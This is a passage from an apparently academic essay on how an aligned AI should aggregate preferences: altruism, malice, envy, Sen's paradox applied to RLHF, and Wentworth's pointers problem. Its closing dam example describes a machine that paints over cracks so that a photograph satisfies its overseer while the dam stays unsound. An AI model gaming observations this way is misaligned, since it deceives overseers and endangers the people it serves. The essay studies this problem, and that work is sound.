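| 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.55 | 3.82 | 6.37 |
| 2.6 | 10.4 (Bob's own choice) | 1.61 | 4.03 | 5.64 |

This result does not depend on the square roots. The total is flat at the machine's optimum, so a very small transfer from Alice to Bob leaves it unchanged. Alice is selfish, so she loses from the transfer, and Bob must gain exactly what she loses. For any two caring factors, the same algebra shows that Bob would resist such a transfer only if $C_{AB} \times C_{BA}$ were greater than 1. When Alice is selfish, the product is zero however much Bob loves her.

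Russell asks anyone who finds Bob's attitude unrealistic to imagine that Alice is his newborn daughter. If Bob has a caring factor of 2, meaning that he values her well-being at twice his own, the machine gives her 11.7 units and leaves him 1.3. Bob would have given her 10.4 and kept 2.6, so he would want 1.3 units back. The machine gives her more than he would because it counts her well-being twice for his preferences and once for hers. Russell's remark does fit other situations. Bob would refuse a transfer to himself from an equal split. He might also refuse one if the machine had already taken everything he had, because the total it maximizes need not be flat at that extreme.

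Bob's higher utility is also weak consolation, because it includes a term that Alice's lacks, and he would have had 3.82 if the machine had ignored his kindness. With these square-root utilities, a person who cares about a selfish companion does better when the machine ignores the caring, unless the caring factor is above about 1.5. This gives people a reason to mislead the machine. Bob does better by hiding his affection, and could get his favourite split by pretending to be mildly spiteful, with a caring factor of −0.5. In the assistance games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, by contrast, the one human shared a reward with the robot, so she had every reason to teach it.

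The result also depends on how the machine scales Bob's utility. His choices show only that he weighs Alice half as heavily as himself. Weights of 1 for himself and 0.5 for Alice fit those choices, but so do 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1, as Alice's weights do. With the second pair, Alice's well-being has a total weight of 4/3 and Bob's has 2/3, so the machine gives her 10.4 units and him 2.6. Russell thinks comparisons of utility between people are meaningful, and suspects that people's scales rarely differ by very large factors. A machine could start from broad assumptions about scales and refine them by observation. But observing Bob can't settle whether someone who cares about two people should have more total say than someone who cares about one.

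Alice and Bob might care about each other's total utility, not just intrinsic well-being. Then his happiness depends on hers, which depends on his. Russell notes that such a loop sometimes has a stable solution. With two people, solving the equations divides both weights in the total by $1 - C_{AB}C_{BA}$, so this complication doesn't change the split as long as the product of the caring factors is below 1.

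### Personal and external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a defensible utilitarianism would leave out preferences like Bob's for Alice. He called a preference **personal** if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and **external** if it is for the assignment of goods or opportunities to others. In one of his examples, a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he holds black people in contempt, an external one. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, reconstructs Dworkin's argument and the debate that followed.

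External preferences can also be kind. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do, and Dworkin would leave out his preference as well. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, in its entry *Preference*, reports that critics have doubted whether anyone can draw the line between personal and external preferences. One reason, Chang points out, is that if having one's wishes for other people come true is itself a "good", every external preference is also a personal one, so Dworkin needs a narrower meaning of "good".

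Dworkin thought utilitarianism was appealing because it treats each person's wishes as equal to anyone else's. Once external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends partly on his neighbours and "the respect or affection they have for him". Dworkin called this a form of double counting. In the 13-unit example, Alice's well-being counts once in her own utility and again at half weight in Bob's, while Bob's well-being counts only once.

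Critics made the opposite charge. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said that leaving out external preferences looks more like "undercounting" the people who hold them, and the law professor C. Edwin Baker called it "half counting". In their view, the machine counts each of Bob's and Alice's preferences once, and one of Bob's happens to be about Alice. In the version with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, Alice and Bob have one unit of influence each, and Bob has chosen to devote a third of his to her.

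Each side is right about a different kind of equality. Adding up all preferences treats people equally as sources of preferences, but not as people whose lives can go well or badly, because those whom others love get more weight. Chang concludes that the phrase "double counting" begs the question, since it describes the sum correctly only if one has already decided that external preferences should not count. Dworkin wrote in 1985 that he meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) similarly presents the fault as a moral inconsistency in valuing one preference twice, whatever the effect on the total.

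Dworkin later argued that a utilitarian cannot stay neutral toward political theories that contradict utilitarianism. Chang replies that this argument does not apply to ordinary affection, because a father who loves his daughter is not asserting a theory. Chang would still leave partial affections out of social decisions, arguing that an observer committed to equal concern for everyone would give no weight to an interest that rests on unequal concern. This seems right for a government deciding which town gets a hospital, but less obviously right for a machine that helps a family run its household, where most members expect unequal concern from one another.

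The other main objection to Dworkin is that his rule **discards things people care about**. Chang considers an ascetic who lives frugally so that others can have more, and environmentalists who spend their time recycling. A planner who ignored external preferences would count only what these people give up, and would have a reason to get the ascetic to consume more and the environmentalists to recycle less. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the example of an opera singer who would not perform for the fee alone but does so because they enjoy pleasing an audience. They said that Dworkin's theory implies the singer should not be allowed on stage. Chang presumes that Dworkin did not intend to endorse such policies, but argues that his definition of welfare implies them. An assistant built to the same definition would treat Ruth's donations to the forest as money lost, and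 might keep suggesting ways for her to spend the money on herself.

Chang proposes counting moral and altruistic convictions when they guide a person's own life, and leaving them out when they are about how others should fare or behave. The ascetic could then go on being frugal. Bob could give Alice some of his share, but his affection for her would not reduce the share the machine gives him to start with.

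### Ng's proposal to add up welfare

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, accepts the double-counting objection but thinks Dworkin's solution removes too much. Ng would add up people's welfare instead of their preferences. He means happiness by welfare, and in *From preference to happiness* (2003) he defines happiness as the excess of a person's good feelings over bad ones during some period. His example has the same structure as Russell's. The first person is selfish, and the second has a caring factor of 0.5 for the first.

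| Outcome | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Total welfare | First person's utility | Second person's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The second person prefers x, by 8 to 5, even after her concern for the first person is included. Yet if the planner adds her concern to the total, y scores higher. Counting her concern therefore leads to the outcome she likes less, as it did with Bob. Ng thinks x is clearly better, and his argument does not depend on simple addition. The worse-off person has 2 in both outcomes, but the other person has 7 in x and only 6 in y.

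Ng (1990) had made the same point about himself in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*. He wrote his own utility as his welfare plus $\alpha$ times the welfare of everyone else, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If society gives everyone else's welfare the same weight as his, he said, he would not want his partial concern for them counted as well.

This argument is strong for people whose caring factors are below 1. Bob would choose to give Alice 2.6 units, and an equal split gives her 6.5, which is already more than he would ask for her. The argument is weaker for the father who would give his daughter 10.4. Ng answers that laws against child neglect should ensure that a child's welfare counts as much as the parents', and that making it count for more would be "correcting a mistake excessively". The father may accept this view of what society owes children and still want his daughter to have more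 than an equal share.

Ng does not leave out every effect of caring. He separates two ways in which one person's fortunes can matter to another:

- **Affective altruism** changes how someone feels. Parents are happy when their children are happy, and people feel bad when they hear of suffering far away. Ng also calls this the "minding" effect.
- **Non-affective altruism** changes what someone chooses beyond any effect on her feelings. A mother may give up more for her child than the pleasure of helping makes up for. Ng calls this the "concerning" effect.

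Ng would leave out the second but count the first, because the feelings are part of the person's own welfare. He argues that a mother's grief at her child's death could be worse for her than starvation, yet Dworkin's rule would exclude it as external. Dworkin might say that the death also reduces her opportunities, but Ng replies that one can change the example so that only the grief remains.

Several economists told Ng that non-affective altruism does not exist. They reasoned that if someone chooses to help, helping must make her happier. Ng responded with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everyone else 100 trillion. You will be too busy to feel anything during the two seconds, and whichever button you press,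 you will then lose all memory of this world, so you can't feel guilt or satisfaction afterwards. He expects most people to press the second button, and if they do, their choice cannot be an attempt to be happier. His more ordinary example is a soldier who could expect a fairly happy life under occupation but volunteers for a mission that means certain death.

These examples make it hard to maintain that all altruism is a search for good feelings, but they provide little evidence of how common the non-affective kind is. Ng thinks the affective kind is more common. The proportion greatly affects the result of his rule. If Bob's concern for Alice is entirely affective, her well-being adds to his happiness, and a machine that maximises total happiness gives her 9 units and him 4, as in Russell's model. If his concern is entirely non-affective, the machine gives them 6.5 each. If half of it is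 affective, she gets about 7.9.

Bob's choices would be the same in all three cases. A learner would need other evidence, perhaps his reports or moods, to find out how he feels when Alice does well. Ng concedes that happiness is hard to use in practice, and that maximising people's preferences may be the best policy in most instances even if happiness is the ultimate aim.

### A parent, a donor and a person with no friends

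Suppose a mother shares 13 units with her small son and gives his welfare twice the weight of her own, while he cares far less about her. If the machine adds up all preferences, he gets 11.7. If it counts only self-regarding ones, they get 6.5 each. Ng's rule gives a result between these two, depending on how much of her concern she feels. The mother would choose 10.4 for him. From an equal split, she can reach that by giving him 3.9 of her own units, but from 11.7 she would have to take 1.3 from him. Ignoring affection is therefore easier to correct than counting it in full, provided that people can pass on what they receive. Some goods usually can't be passed on, such as an hour of a surgeon's time for the mother's knee.

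When a donor sends money to strangers abroad, the strangers' weight in the total depends on whose utility the machine counts. If it serves everyone, each stranger already has a weight of 1, and the donor's concern is added to that. Many donors together can add a large amount, since each person's weight is 1 plus the sum of everyone else's caring factors for them. If a sick child is in the news and a million people care about her with a factor of 0.001, her weight would be 1,001. An equally sick child who got no news coverage might have a weight of 1 plus her family's concern. The two children's weights would be closer if the machine counted only self-regarding preferences, or if it counted only happiness and the donors felt nothing.

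If the machine serves only the donor, nothing is double counted, because the strangers' interests enter the total only through her preferences. Leaving out her external preferences would therefore give the strangers no weight. If the machine applied Ng's rule to her alone, it would support her giving only to the extent that it made her happier.

Russell gives a reason to expect machines that favor their owners. He imagines a purely impartial robot that leaves its hungry owner to cook her own dinner after a long day because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell thinks household robots will need some loyalty to their owners. The less weight a robot gives to strangers for their own sake, the weaker the case for ignoring what its owner wants for them.

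A person with no friends does worst when all preferences count. Suppose he shares the 13 units with a woman who has ten friends, each with a caring factor of 0.3 for her and no stake in the split. Counting all preferences gives her a weight of 4 and him a weight of 1, so she gets 12.2 units and he gets 0.8. Dworkin's rule gives them 6.5 each. Ng's rule would also give them 6.5 each if the friends' concern were non-affective, but would give him only 0.8 if it were entirely affective.

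Ng accepts this consequence. He describes a lottery to decide which of two people must die. They are alike in age and ability, but one is single with no close friends, and the other has many relatives who love her and would suffer greatly if she died. Most people, he says, would hope that the second survives, and he thinks they would be right, because the relatives' suffering is real and the total does not already include it. Someone who shares Dworkin's worry will object that the first person's life then counts for less because nobody is fond of him. A machine that counted only self-regarding preferences would rank the two outcomes equally, because it would give no weight to the relatives' grief.

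## Whether to leave out hostile, envious and intrusive preferences

Adding up everyone's preferences gives more to people whom others love. It also takes from people whom others hate, and it can reward those who hate them. Suppose Alice and Bob again share 13 units, with each person's well-being equal to the square root of what they receive. This time Alice's caring factor for Bob is −0.5, and Bob doesn't care about Alice either way. The machine maximises

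$$U_A + U_B = (w_A - 0.5\,w_B) + w_B = w_A + 0.5\,w_B.$$

Alice's well-being now has twice the weight of Bob's. Because well-being is the square root of a person's share, twice the weight means four times the share, so she gets 10.4 units and he gets 2.6. If she had been merely selfish, they would have had 6.5 each, so she gains 3.9 units from her ill will. Bob could defend himself by hating her back, because the weights and shares are equal again when both caring factors are −0.5.

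Russell calls preferences like Alice's **negative altruism** and distinguishes them from greed. A greedy person takes from Bob to have more, while a negatively altruistic person is happier when Bob does worse, even if her own well-being stays the same.

Mild hostility from many people can do more damage than strong hostility from one. Slight dislike adds up in the same way as slight concern from many donors, so a hundred people with a caring factor of −0.01 cancel Bob's weight of 1. With 150 such people his weight is −0.5, and the machine would count any harm to him as an improvement, even if nobody received what he lost. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they are disturbed merely by knowing that a small minority is present, and pointed out that a utilitarian sum might favour removing the minority. Ng's proposal to add up happiness instead of preferences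 would not protect the victims either, if the majority really feel this displeasure.

### The case for a filter

The economist John Harsanyi, who did much to base utilitarianism on preferences, thought that hostile ones should not count. As Chang explains his argument, our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill toward Alice gives others a reason to help her, but it can't oblige anyone to help her hurt Bob "out of sheer sadism, ill will, or malice". Harsanyi therefore excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the total. Alice remains a member of the moral community, and her other preferences count in full. In the example, the machine would set her caring factor to zero and give Alice and Bob 6.5 units each.

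Harsanyi later widened the exclusion to all external preferences, including benevolent ones. He adds in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that even if some of these preferences stay in a person's own utility function, they should not enter the social utility function. Similarly, a machine needs to model Alice's malice accurately to predict what she will do, but it could give that malice no weight when deciding what to do itself.

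This partly answers a common worry among Russell's readers. In the forum thread *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a retired writer asks why a machine that learns from human behaviour would not learn to lie, steal and cheat. Another contributor replies that learning about a behaviour does not mean adopting it. Russell says the same about machines that observe sadists. But a machine without malice could still satisfy a person's malicious preferences, so the reply is incomplete without a rule about which preferences count.

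In his 1986 essay *Laundering preferences*, Robert Goodin gives a different reason for such a rule. A total of utilities can't distinguish between the benefit a starving man gets from food and the benefit he gets when someone indulges his sadism. Amartya Sen made the point by comparing two ways a government could make a poor man better off. It could tax a rich man, or let the poor man torture the rich man for pleasure. If each man's utility is the same under both policies, anyone who looks only at utilities must rank the policies equally.

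Goodin proposed "input filters", which discard certain preferences before the rest are added up. He argued that the filters follow from the decision to add up preferences. People choose that method because they think everyone's wishes deserve respect, and a wish that denies others this respect conflicts with the reason for counting it.

Chang surveys several filters, and each lets through something that another would stop.

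| Filter | What it removes | What it still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's original list | Sadism, envy, resentment and malice | Favouring one's own ethnic group out of sympathy |
| Baker | Preferences that deny other people's equal worth | Moral disapproval of other people's sex lives, if it implies nothing about their worth |
| Williams | Distress that people feel only because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards | Dislike that rests on no view at all |
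| Dworkin, and Harsanyi later | All preferences about what others should have | Preferences about one's own life |

### Objections to filtering

Some utilitarians would count every preference. R. M. Hare thought that malicious preferences would prevail only in unrealistic cases, because no real persecutor's desire is strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang replies that the desire need not be strong if enough people share it, as the arithmetic for Bob shows. He adds more ordinary cases, in which racist or xenophobic preferences might decide the outcome on segregation or immigration.

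Hare, and later Kaplow and Shavell, also suggested that frustrating hostile preferences now may lead people to give them up, which could raise total utility in the long run. Chang thinks this makes the case against persecution depend on whether the persecutors can change, and that most people would oppose persecution even if the persecutors could not change.

Chang also rejects the compromise of giving hostile preferences little weight. If a machine gave them a tenth of their normal weight, it would take a thousand people with a factor of −0.01, instead of a hundred, to cancel Bob's well-being. A system with millions of users could easily reach that number, so the reduced weight would protect Bob only from small groups.

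**Respect for preferences.** Harsanyi also held a principle of "preference autonomy", which says that the ultimate test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, asks on what basis anyone who accepts this principle can exclude a preference. The two are compatible because the principle concerns what is good for Alice, while the exclusion concerns what others owe her. Bob's misery may make Alice's life go better by her own standards, but it doesn't follow that Bob, or a machine that serves them both, has to supply it.

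Harsanyi also distinguished people's actual preferences from the ones they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully, and he thought only the latter should count. De Vita warns that this lets paternalism back in, since officials can always say that people "truly" want what the officials prefer. The distinction also does not reliably exclude malicious preferences. Learning the facts will end hatred that rests on a false rumour, but a sadist may already know the facts and still want to hurt people. Designers who want to exclude his preference would do better to admit that he has it and refuse to count it.

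Someone has to decide which preferences to exclude, and some cases are hard. Harsanyi's list of exclusions includes resentment. But a tenant may resent a landlord who kept her deposit, and a shopkeeper may want a thief to go to prison. In the two-person formula both have negative caring factors, as a sadist does, yet many people would say that the thief deserves prison. A designer who excluded every preference with a negative caring factor would discard the shopkeeper's sense of justice along with the sadist's cruelty. Chang's survey suggests that philosophers are unlikely to agree on one list. But leaving every preference in is also a decision, and it harms people who are unpopular.

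**Some personal preferences rest on hostile ones.** Chang's rule allows for convictions that guide a person's own life, which covers a wish not to encounter pornography in public. But a man who despises an ethnic group may also say that he only wants to enjoy his street, and that the group's members spoil it for him. His discomfort may be genuine, but he can't have what he wants unless they leave. If he could satisfy the preference by choosing a different café, Chang's rule would leave him free to do so. Limits on public displays also burden other people, so the two cases are not sharply distinct. Dworkin would allow such limits only because nobody can separate moral condemnation from plain taste in what people say they want.

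Courts have had to apply such filters. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the United States Supreme Court held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had remarried, to a man of another race. The Court accepted that private prejudice may be beyond the law's reach, but ruled that the law could not give it effect.

### Envy and pride

Designers might extend the filter from malice to envy and pride. Russell (2019) does so in one line of his lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*: "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". In his book of the same year, however, he thinks it reasonable for designers to put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" against sadism and malice, but sees difficulties in treating envy and pride the same way.

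The case for treating them alike is mathematical. Suppose Alice is ahead of Bob and takes pride in the gap, with weight $p$, while Bob envies her with weight $e$:

$$U_A = w_A + p\,(w_A - w_B), \qquad U_B = w_B - e\,(w_A - w_B).$$

Alice and Bob are each happier when the other loses, as if both were mild sadists. Russell repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his animals and one of his children, but said he was happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. One anecdote is poor evidence of how people usually feel, but Russell thinks envy and pride are much more common than sadism. He points to positional goods, such as a prestigious address, which people value partly because others don't have them. A machine can't improve Alice's relative position without worsening Bob's.

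Adding the two utilities shows what the machine would do with these feelings:

$$U_A + U_B = w_A + w_B + (p - e)(w_A - w_B).$$

If pride and envy are equally strong, they cancel and the machine can ignore both. If envy is stronger, the machine has a reason to narrow the gap between people, or to widen it if pride is stronger. Leaving out envy but keeping pride, perhaps because envy seems worse, would therefore favour whoever is already ahead. Leaving out both would remove a pressure toward equality in any society where people mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead.

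Russell's own reason for caution is that these feelings may be essential to self-esteem. He cites social identity theorists, who hold that people's self-worth depends on their standing within a group and on the group's standing among others. A runner who wants to win a race wants everyone else to lose it. If a machine ignored her wish to come first, it might have little reason to help her train for the race rather than jog in the park.

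One could try to change these preferences instead of ignoring them. Russell hopes that people who deal every day with purely altruistic machines may become less proud and envious. He is much more wary of setting out to make people less envious, and says that deliberate preference engineering on a global scale calls for "extreme caution".

### A filter needs to know what it is removing

A machine can leave out envy only if it can identify it. Suppose it must choose on behalf of Ana, who is generous but envious, and Carla, who makes the same choices without any envy. Both of these splits leave the woman behind the other person:

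| | 2 for her, 7 for the other person | 3 for her, 4 for the other person | The machine chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either woman, nothing removed | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3 and 4 |
| Ana, envy removed | 5.5 | 5.0 | 2 and 7 |
| Carla, envy removed | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3 and 4 |

Both women would choose the second split. A machine that filters out envy would take one point from Ana so that the other person gets three more, but it would leave Carla's choice alone. If the machine had only their choices as evidence, it would have to rely on its designers' assumptions about how common envy is. Russell gives this difficulty as his other reason for caution.

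Malice and greed can be equally hard to tell apart. When a fixed sum is at stake, a selfish person and a spiteful one both take everything. Only a different kind of choice, such as an offer to destroy some of Bob's units at no gain to Alice, would show whether she is selfish or spiteful. Passing emotions also cause mistakes about what people prefer. Russell imagines an angry woman who slaps a ten-year-old and may regret it at once. He says a machine should usually attribute the slap to frustration and poor self-control, not to a taste for cruelty.

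Another option is to filter the training data. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests removing human feedback that could select for spite, and not selecting AI agents for outperforming one another. It accepts that a less spiteful AI might be easier for others to exploit, but not that this makes reducing spite a bad idea. Filtering has the same identification problem, since someone must judge which feedback is spiteful. A model that never saw spite in its data might also be slow to detect it in a user.

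### Preferences about other people's private lives

Many intrusive preferences involve no ill will. A father may want his grown daughter to go to church because he loves her. Such preferences concern what other people do, so a caring factor can't represent them. Sen showed in 1970 that they cause a problem even for a rule that has to meet only very modest requirements.

In Sen's example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom Chang calls the prude and the lewd. The prude doesn't want to read the book, but the thought of the lewd enjoying it distresses him even more. The lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy the prude's embarrassment more.

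| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reads it |
| The lewd | The prude reads it | The lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen asked a rule for making social choices to meet three conditions. It must work whatever preferences people have. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it must rank the first higher (the weak Pareto principle). And at least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes, which is meant to be a pair that differs only in that person's private life. No rule can meet all three, and the book shows why:

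- "The lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what the lewd reads, so his preference decides, and "the lewd reads it" ranks higher.
- "Nobody reads it" and "the prude reads it" differ only in what the prude reads, so "nobody reads it" ranks higher.
- Both people prefer "the prude reads it" to "the lewd reads it", so the first of these ranks higher.

The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome the rule picks, another one beats it. This problem is not specific to the book. Suppose one person decides between $a$ and $b$, and another decides between $c$ and $d$. The first person ranks the outcomes $d, a, b, c$ from best to worst, and the second ranks them $b, c, d, a$. Their rights put $a$ above $b$ and $c$ above $d$. Both of them prefer $b$ to $c$ and $d$ to $a$, which completes another circle. The circle remains when more people are added if they share those last two preferences.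 If two people had the right to decide between the same pair, their rights would conflict whenever they disagreed about it.

A filter that counts only personal preferences breaks the circle by giving the book to the lewd person, but both people would rather the prude read it. Kaplow and Shavell use conflicts of this kind to argue against every principle of fairness that depends on anything besides people's utilities, since any such principle will sometimes make everyone worse off. Sen concluded instead that society should sometimes refuse what everyone wants if they want it for meddlesome reasons.

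Chang prefers a solution from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who let people waive their rights. The prude can agree to read the book if the lewd agrees not to. Each then gives up a private preference to satisfy an intrusive one that he holds more strongly, and nobody else imposes the trade. Sen objected that the lewd can't make sure the prude reads the book, and that either might refuse on principle to bargain. Chang answers that the first problem is practical, and that a person who refuses does not prefer the trade after all, so there is no unanimous wish to violate. A machine that followed Chang would ignore intrusive preferences when people disagree and respect them when everyone affected consents. This seems a sensible rule for two neighbours, though a machine with many users could rarely get everyone's consent.

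### From private choices to model outputs

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to RLHF, with raters as the people and a language model's possible responses as the outcomes. Mishra concludes that no democratic method of training can respect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater, and that any model trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". Mishra recommends building models for particular groups and tasks instead of one model for everybody.

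In Mishra's example, the three possible outputs are that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that the matter is complicated. Rater A ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". Rater B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra says that respecting the raters' rights puts "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated", which leaves an inconsistency.

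These rankings are consistent, with "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last. Putting "not fascist" first doesn't violate the Pareto principle, because it is B's favourite and so there is no alternative that both raters prefer. The rankings would form a circle only if both raters preferred "fascist" to "not fascist", and B doesn't. This example is therefore not a case of Sen's theorem, though the theorem is still true.

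Sen's condition gives a person the final say over choices that affect only her, such as the colour of her own walls. If a company trains one model for everybody, what the model says about a political party reaches all its users and may affect the party's members and opponents. No rater has a private claim to decide that, so Sen's condition doesn't apply and his paradox doesn't arise. The raters still disagree, though, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem on the limits of voting rules, which Mishra also discusses, doesn't depend on private choices.

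The theorem carries over better when the model can give different answers to different people. Suppose it can write an explicit story for the prude, for the lewd or for neither. The prude would rather receive the story himself than let the lewd have it, and the lewd would most like the prude to receive it. The conflict is the same as in the library book example, so no rule can both satisfy the Pareto principle and leave each user in charge of his own conversations.

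Even then, Mishra's conclusion is too strong. Sen proved that every rule fails for some set of preferences, but those may not be the ones people actually have. If users care more about their own conversations than about other people's, the circle doesn't arise. A developer can also let each user decide whether the model writes explicit stories for her, and accept that some pairs of busybodies would both have preferred a swap. Mishra's example of a student who doesn't want to see racist language in a classroom tool is easier to handle, because a setting on that student's account could help without changing what anyone else sees.

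Ordinary RLHF has a simpler fault that doesn't depend on Sen's theorem. A rater who marks down an explicit story may dislike reading such stories, or may want nobody to read them, and her rating is the same either way. Dworkin saw this problem in elections, where we can't tell from a vote how much of it reflects what the voter wants for herself and how much reflects how she wants others to live. He proposed protecting certain liberties from majority vote, especially where intrusive preferences would probably decide the result. Developers could similarly stop using ratings to settle private matters. They would have to decide which matters are private, but unlike developers who try to filter out envy, they would not have to identify anyone's motives.

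### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would limit the influence of preferences much more broadly. They argue that representing the variety of human values, the aim of pluralistic alignment, is the wrong main goal for AI. They propose a "floor" that no group's preferences can override. The system must aim for competence, meaning advice that works, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. For example, it may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a testimonial. Above the floor, it should adapt to local conventions and to real disagreements about values, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

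They support this with surveys of what large populations do and believe. About 30% of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Well over two billion adults live in countries where majorities reject homosexuality. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten respondents say people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections.

The figure on punishment reflects the values people report, but the figure on *wasta* reflects what they think happens around them. Someone who hates *wasta* could give the same answer as someone who approves of it. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, which is closer to evidence of what they approve of.

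Defenders of pluralism can reply that pluralists already accept limits. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge this and object only that pluralists treat the limits as secondary. Defenders can also reply that describing a view differs from acting on it. For example, a model can explain why many parents hit their children without advising anyone to do so.

A defender could also say that the floor is a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it is judged by something other than popularity, as accuracy is judged by the facts. This reply works well for accuracy but less well for competence, because they concede that someone must choose which outcome to measure, and that educational advice could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. That choice is the kind of value judgment that pluralists want people to make for themselves.

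Leaving out a preference may also harm the person who holds it. Kazeev and Phan describe the use of connections as a rational response to bad institutions, but they don't want AI to help people adapt to the practice, because that would keep the institutions going. Yet a graduate in Beirut whose assistant won't help her write to a well-placed uncle may lose the job to someone with fewer scruples, and her loss achieves no reform if hiring stays the same.

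The floor leaves many questions about hostile preferences open. Its accuracy requirement rules out telling parents that beating children is good for them, and its lawfulness requirement rules out helping with bribes. But corporal punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries still criminalise consensual same-sex activity. Kazeev and Phan answer that they use "lawfulness" to mean the predictable and impersonal application of rules, not obedience to every statute, and that safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain. In that case, those limits, rather than the floor, protect people from cruel laws, and the floor doesn't explain where the limits come from.

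Kazeev and Phan also say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark and so "must be aggregated", which returns them to the sum in which people gain by being hostile. An assistant could help Alice secure 10.4 of the 13 units competently, truthfully and within the law, but its designers would still have to decide whether her ill will toward Bob should count.

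## What a preference about unseen things refers to

A machine can count the units it gives to Alice and Bob, but it can't directly observe the pain of Ruth's brother, which even Ruth has to infer. If designers decide that her wish for his health should count, they still have to specify what state of the world would satisfy it. In his post *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) called this the main conceptual obstacle to alignment, the project of making AI do what people want.

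### From light to ghosts

Wentworth starts with an idealised person who has a model of the world and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility under it. The argument has four steps:

1. Most of the things in the person's model are latent variables. Ruth's eyes receive light, and from the light she infers that there is a tree or a car in front of her.
2. Her utility depends on the things she infers, not on the light.
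3. She wants those things to be as she hopes, which is more than wanting to think that they are. Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If a technician removed the plaque at the last minute, you might never find out, but you wouldn't have got what you paid for.
4. Some of the things that people infer don't exist. A man may want ghosts to be happy, and he wants them to be happy in fact. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine should do for him.

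Because the man wants ghosts to be happy, and not just to seem happy, the machine has to look at the world instead of his beliefs. But "happy ghost" gets its meaning from those beliefs, and the world may contain nothing that fits.

The same conflict can arise over ordinary things. A machine that uses Ruth's model of the world inherits her mistakes, but a more accurate model of its own may have no variable for the thing she cares about. Wentworth's pointers problem is to define what it means for variables in the machine's model, or in the world, to correspond to the latent variables in hers, and to find out which ones do, if any.

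### Three objectives for one dam

Suppose Ruth's brother lives below a dam, and cracks have appeared on its face. Ruth wants the dam to be sound. She lives far away, and will see only a photograph of the face after a machine has finished work. The machine has three options, which all cost the same:

- paint over the cracks;
- inject grout into them from a tunnel inside the dam, which leaves the face looking as it did;
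- drill drains under the foundation to relieve water pressure, which also leaves the face as it was.

Let $S$ be 1 if the dam is sound afterwards and 0 if it isn't, and let Ruth's utility equal $S$. Write $P_R$ for probabilities in Ruth's model and $P_M$ for probabilities in the machine's. The machine could choose its action $a$ to maximise Ruth's estimate after the fact,

$$J_1(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P_M(\cdot \mid a)}\big[P_R(S=1 \mid o)\big],$$

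where $o$ is the photograph she sees. It could maximise her expectation beforehand, when she hears the plan,

$$J_2(a) = P_R(S=1 \mid a).$$

Or it could maximise its own estimate of whether the dam will be sound,

$$J_3(a) = P_M(\phi(Y)=1 \mid a).$$

Here $Y$ stands for the quantities in the machine's model, such as water pressures and the density of the concrete. The function $\phi$ specifies which values of $Y$ amount to what Ruth means by a sound dam.

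Ruth thinks a dam has a 95% chance of being sound if its face is smooth and a 40% chance if its face is cracked. She has heard good things about grout, but she expects holes under a dam to weaken it. The machine has measured the water pressure and identified it as the probable main cause of the cracks.

| What the machine does | Ruth's estimate after the photograph ($J_1$) | Ruth's expectation when told the plan ($J_2$) | The machine's estimate ($J_3$) |
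|---|---|---|---|
| Paints over the cracks | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Grouts the cracks from inside | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Drills drains | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

A machine that maximises $J_1$ paints the dam. It has to predict how Ruth will react to a photograph, but it doesn't need a model of what makes a dam structurally sound. Wentworth describes a machine that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks pictures of mass graves low, but in some worlds the killings don't appear in any picture, so the machine may infer that people prefer massacres to be hidden.

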